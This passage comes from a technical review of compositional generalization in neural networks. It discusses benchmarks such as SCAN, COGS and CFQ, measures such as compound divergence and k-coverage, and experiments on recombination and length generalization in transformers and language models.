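Recombination succeeded on Shapes3D and in most attempts with CRAFT on the simpler robot task, but it failed on MPI3D and with the robots after standard fine-tuning. These results do not consistently match the success that people usually expect when they call recombination interpolation, or the failure that others expect when they call it extrapolation. Ordinary interpolation also failed on MPI3D, so even in its usual sense the word does not reliably indicate success.

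The reinforcement-learning survey's prediction that unseen combinations are easier than values beyond the familiar range is somewhat more accurate. It matches the median scores of Schott and colleagues on three of the four datasets, all but dSprites. But it doesn't hold for every network. On MPI3D, a DenseNet trained from scratch scored 44.0 on composition and 7.0 on extrapolation, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs scored 23.8 and 54.1.

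Treating recombination as a separate category avoids these errors, but the category is a poor predictor of difficulty, since median scores within it range from 23.8 to 99.8. The number of components that have already occurred together and the design of the network are better predictors.

### Testing the hull on its own

Of these studies, Denamganaï and Walker's comes closest to isolating the effect of the convex hull. Their two splits have the same components, the same number of training combinations and the same pattern of connections between values. Only the order of the values differs, but this changes both whether test combinations fall inside the hull and how far they are from the training data.

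Results from Denamganaï and Walker's grouped split could help separate the effect of being inside the hull from the effect of distance to the training combinations. Suppose the orientation has an unmarked value, and the marked values run from 0 to 3. The positions (2, 2) and (2, 0) are both two steps from the nearest training combination, because changing a 2 to a 4 reaches one. But (2, 2) lies on the edge of the hull, which counts as inside, while (2, 0) lies outside it. If the hull matters apart from distance, networks should do better on combinations like (2, 2) than on equally distant ones like (2, 0). Denamganaï and Walker report accuracy only for the whole test set, so their results don't show whether this happens.

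A new experiment could withhold a block of combinations from the middle of the space. Camposampiero and colleagues always withheld a corner, and they note that a block elsewhere might be easier for networks that can interpolate but not extrapolate. A middle block would lie inside the convex hull of the training data, but it would also have training data on all sides, so the researchers would need to compare test combinations at equal distances from that data. They would also need factors with a real order, such as size or position.

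## Unseen combinations in language and reasoning

In most of the picture experiments, every input had the same factors, such as one colour, one shape and one position. Sentences fit this scheme less well. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but mean different things, because each word's role matters. Sentences also vary in length, and one can sit inside another, as in "Ann said that cats chase dogs". Chains of reasoning also vary in length, and a later step can use the result of an earlier one. A product set requires a fixed list of factors, so whether a new sentence belongs to it depends on how someone turns sentences into such a list.

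### A familiar word in an unfamiliar role

COGS, a benchmark by Kim and Linzen (2020), tests whether networks can turn English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. In one case, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject during training but as an object during testing. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks often get such sentences wrong.

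If the factors of a simple sentence are its subject, verb and object, then "hedgehog" is a familiar subject but an unfamiliar object, so "the girl saw the hedgehog" lies outside the product set. Similarly, in Marcus's odd numbers, the digit 1 was familiar in every position except the last.

But each word in a sentence could also count as a combination of two factors, a word and a role. If training contains "hedgehog" as a subject and "dog" as both subject and object, then "hedgehog" as an object is a new combination of familiar components, like the blue square. A path connects "hedgehog" to the object role, because "hedgehog" shares the subject role with "dog", which also appears as an object.

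Whether an unseen combination counts as interpolation or extrapolation for a network depends on how the network encodes words and their roles. A network that binds words to roles with tensor products, as in the previous section, can build "hedgehog as object" from lists of numbers it has already learned. If the network instead has an unrelated code for every word in every role, training never adjusts the code for "hedgehog as object" because that combination is absent from the training data.

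### "Jump" alone and in phrases

In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, networks must turn commands into action sequences, such as "run twice" into RUN RUN. In its best-known split, the training set contains every command without the word "jump", plus "jump" on its own. The test set contains all the other commands with "jump", such as "jump twice" and "run after jump left".

In the training data, "jump" appears as a complete command but never as a word that "twice" modifies. If the word before "twice" is a factor, its training values include "run", "walk" and "look" but not "jump", so "jump twice" lies outside the product set. If the factors are instead the action and the pattern of the command, "jump twice" lies inside the product set. The training data fit both descriptions, and they would also fit an odd language in which "jump twice" means something other than jumping two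 times.

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, explains how a network can nevertheless get the test right. The network gives each word one code for its syntax and another for its meaning. It then works in two steps:

1. The syntax codes of the whole command determine which input word the network uses for each output action.
2. The meaning code of that word determines the action.

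If "jump" has its own syntax code, step 1 receives a sequence of codes for "jump twice" that never occurred in training. If "jump" shares a syntax code with "run", step 1 receives the same sequence for "jump twice" as for "run twice". The network then uses the first word for both actions, and the meaning code it learned for "jump" from the one-word command produces JUMP JUMP.

A network can answer every training example correctly without giving the four action words the same syntax code. Li therefore penalises the entropy of the codes, which favours having few distinct ones. He proves, partly by a computer search, that the lowest-entropy codes that still fit the training data give all four words the same syntax code. In effect, the penalty makes the network treat words as grammatically alike unless the data show a difference.

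Li's general theorem requires every part of the network to receive only familiar inputs at test time, even though the whole command is new. He presents this as part of a necessary and sufficient condition. The proof of sufficiency is informative, but the proof of necessity assumes, or assumes something equivalent to, the claim that no model can provably recombine without familiar inputs to its parts.

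### Longer expressions

A test can also use familiar words and rules in longer expressions than any in training. If each position in a sentence is a factor and every training sentence has at most eight words, the ninth position has no values in training. Handling a ninth word requires a rule that the network can keep applying, which is different from putting familiar words into familiar positions. COGS contains both kinds of test. Some of its test sentences nest three or more prepositional phrases, while training sentences nest at most two.

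In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) separate the two problems. They studied a training method that Lake and Baroni had offered as evidence that ordinary networks can recombine systematically. Each exercise uses a new invented language, and the network sees 14 input-output examples before answering questions in it. A small transformer answered 95.2% of the standard test questions correctly.

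No input or output in training was longer than eight tokens. When the researchers gave the network the first eight tokens of a longer answer, it stopped there with a probability of at least 98%. Its accuracy fell from 64.5% on inputs of eight tokens to 16.3% on inputs of nine. The network failed to extrapolate to longer sequences, and it would have failed even if it recombined short expressions perfectly.

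Other tests used only lengths seen in training. One paired the left side of a familiar kind of rule with a right side that had appeared only in other kinds of rule. Accuracy was 95%, compared with 96% for familiar pairings. When a rule changed something that had been fixed throughout training, such as the position of the function word, the two networks tested scored 13% to 45%. The examples demonstrated both kinds of rule equally often. In some of the altered cases the transformer could not reproduce the examples, but scores were also low where it could. One would expect this difference if new pairings recombine familiar components and the altered rules contain an unfamiliar one.

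Familiar components were not always enough for the transformer to handle a new combination. In another test, one function, f, reversed its arguments and another, g, kept them in order. The examples showed f and g together in both orders. The transformer correctly answered every question that chained f three times, but none that used the chain f, g, f. Both chains are equally long, so length can't explain the failure. When the researchers split the f, g, f chain into an inner and an outer part and asked about each separately, the transformer got both right 98.8% of the time.

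### Grading how new a test is

Such results are hard to describe with a yes-or-no label. Keysers and colleagues proposed a graded alternative in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). They call the basic rules and words behind an example its atoms, and the ways those atoms combine its compounds. Two divergences measure how much the training and test sets differ in their atoms and in their compounds. Both have the form:

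D = 1 − Σ pᵢ^α × qᵢ^(1−α)

Here pᵢ is the share of atom or compound i in the training set, and qᵢ is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs there.

Suppose a test uses two compounds equally often. If they make up 90% and 10% of the training compounds, the compound divergence is only about 0.04. If the second never occurs in training, the divergence is about 0.46.

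Keysers and colleagues recommend tests with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest possible compound divergence. They applied this method to CFQ, a large set of questions about films and people that a model must translate into database queries. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study, the accuracy of three standard networks fell strongly as compound divergence rose. The same was true of networks designed for recombination.

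A high compound divergence doesn't show whether the training data determine the answer. If the training set contains red squares and blue circles in equal numbers, and the test set contains red circles and blue squares in equal numbers, the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. This split is ideal by both measures but fails the connectivity test. The original toy example, with only blue squares in the test set, has an atom divergence of about 0.42, which exceeds the recommended limit, even though an additive rule would determine the answer. CFQ's answers may well be determined, because it has many overlapping compounds, but the divergences alone can't establish this.

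Divergence describes a whole test set. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) predict which individual items are hard by looking for small pieces of a program that are missing from the training data. They draw the program the model must produce as a graph, with lines connecting each symbol to the symbols directly inside it and to its neighbours on the same level. A local structure is a connected piece of this graph with two to four symbols. For example, the query for "What states border Texas?" nests the symbols `answer`, `state`, `next_to`, `stateid` and `texas`, in that order. The pair `next_to` and `stateid` is a local structure because `stateid` is directly inside `next_to`, but `state` and `stateid` on their own are not, because no line connects them.

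Bogin and colleagues propose that a test item is hard if its program contains a local structure that never occurred in training. This rule predicted success and failure on five datasets better than the alternatives they compared. They also used it to build harder tests and to choose more useful training examples when the number was limited.

Whether a combination counts as new depends on the size of the pieces being compared. In the example with f and g, every neighbouring pair was familiar, but the group f, g, f was not. A measure based only on pairs would class the item as easy, while one based on groups of three would detect the unfamiliar group.

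### Replacing one part with an equivalent part

The measures so far compare inputs or programs without using the training answers. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define a region called k-coverage that uses the answers too. Two fragments are equivalent if they share at least k contexts and give the same output in every shared context. The k-coverage of a training set contains every input that can be turned into a training input by swapping equivalent fragments.

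A parity task from Li's paper shows how this works. Training contains all strings of three binary digits except 100 and 110. The strings 101 and 011 both have an even number of 1s, so "10" and "01" give the same answer before a final 1. A learner that also treats them as interchangeable before a final 0 will correctly label 100 as odd, because 010 is odd. A learner that adds up a separate contribution from each digit cannot compute parity, but substitution solves this task.

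Chang and colleagues trained transformers on a two-step task. One random table maps the first two symbols to an intermediate result, and a second maps that result and the third symbol to the answer. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, a single shared context was enough to put every test item built from familiar steps inside the coverage. But the transformers learned items with more shared contexts much faster and more reliably. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%.

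They also prove that the number of examples this kind of learning needs grows roughly as n to the power of 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of symbols. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. Making the network about 20 times larger did not change the exponent.

Writing out intermediate results reduced the data requirement, whose exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76 in a three-step task. Writing them out helped less when one symbol affected both steps of a two-step task, because two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share that symbol. The training data therefore provide less evidence about each substitution.

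The tables are random so that they lack other patterns a model could use, such as a function that ignores one of its inputs or the same function appearing in both steps. Coverage therefore limits only what a model can learn through substitution.

### Chains of functions

A new sequence of steps may also have the same overall effect as one seen in training. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as finding that letter without sorting. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that a sequence should count as unseen only if its overall effect differs from that of every training sequence.

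Researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings. When the functions were random one-to-one replacements of letters, models that gave only the final answer scored 0% on new sequences, even those with just two functions. Similar models did well on new sequences of functions such as sorting and removing consonants. They did much worse when the researchers prevented sequences with similar effects from appearing in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was 4% when the two sets shared no equivalent sequences and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

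The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs agreed on as little as 1% of inputs, so the strict split removes merely similar sequences as well as true duplicates. Still, the 0% score with random replacements, where no equivalents existed, supports their explanation.

Models that wrote out every intermediate result were almost perfect on random splits of both kinds of function. But their accuracy, like that of the other models, fell steadily the more the positions of functions differed between training and test. A model may have seen "sort" in training but never as the first step, just as it may have seen "hedgehog" but never as a grammatical object.

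The equivalence effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, when it predicted the outputs of computer programs. Additional training helped a lot if it included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly if it didn't.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a condition under which familiar reasoning steps can combine. It distinguishes skills, such as substituting an expression into an equation, from routing, which determines which earlier result a skill uses. Its "local witness" condition requires every local arrangement of skills and routing in a new problem to have occurred in some training problem. For example, if a problem requires substituting an earlier result into a later equation, training must have included a compatible case of that step, but need not have included the whole solution. Meeting the condition guarantees that the steps fit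 together, but only if the model has already identified the skills and routing correctly.

The experiments used 24 string functions as skills. A language model first learned to imitate worked three-step solutions. It then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. The table shows the model's accuracy on new four-step problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
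| worked solutions only | 4.8% |
| plus practice on single skills | 14.8% |
| plus practice on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Practising the skills separately helped much less, which fits the local witness condition, because isolated practice never shows how to use the result of one skill in another. Another experiment removed a third of the skills from the practice problems. Adding them back as isolated exercises did not restore performance on longer problems, but adding back problems that combined them with other skills largely did.

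These four-step problems test greater length as well as new combinations. A separate experiment avoided the extra length by training on problems of two and three steps, but accuracy was still much lower on new combinations. On new three-step combinations, it was 22% after imitation and 55% after reinforcement learning, compared with 83% and 98% on combinations from training.

### Language models on standard tests

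Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on the older language benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) trained two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to imitate correct outputs and then rewarded them for fully correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In GeoQuery, the model turns geography questions into database queries.

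| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" in new phrases | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

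Both models did worse on the length tests than on the recombination tests from the same dataset, and the difference was especially large on SCAN. This supports treating length separately from recombination. The CFQ splits have the maximum compound divergence, yet both models answered about four fifths of the questions correctly.

Training with rewards mainly made the model more likely to give a correct answer on the first try, and the imitation-trained model could already produce many of those answers. When each Llama model gave ten answers to each SCAN length question, at least one was correct for 23.8% of the questions, whether or not the model had been trained with rewards.

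High scores on such tests may not show recombination, because the model may have seen the withheld combinations during pretraining. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) calls this combination leakage.

Tasks that combine more components also remain harder for some models. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested models on web pages built from familiar parts. As the number of parts rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. If each part had a fixed and independent chance of failure, the scores for eight parts would be about 65% and 92%. Having many parts together therefore added difficulty, which could come from longer pages and instructions as well as from new combinations. A method that learns simple environments at test time raised the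 eight-part scores to 61% and 88%.

These models are all small, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 could have lower error rates.

### Compositional codes without recombination

A model can fail on new combinations even if its internal code is compositional. McCoy and colleagues approximated the codes of several language models with sums of tensor products, then edited these codes to see whether the models' answers changed as intended. When GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, received −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the code for 3 with the code for 8 changed its answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time.

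McCoy and colleagues also withheld some pairs of words and roles while fitting their approximation. For almost all the models, the approximation still predicted the codes for those pairs far better than chance, which shows that the codes follow a regular pattern. This doesn't show that the language models can handle new pairs, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the approximation, and the models had trained as usual.

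The failures may occur because training creates the pattern only for combinations it contains. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that stores a separate list of numbers for each word. In its codes, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in training, its numbers would not have moved to the right place, even though that place could still be calculated from the other three words. Something similar could happen with "hedgehog" as an object. It is still unknown whether this happens in modern networks, which compute their codes instead of looking them up.
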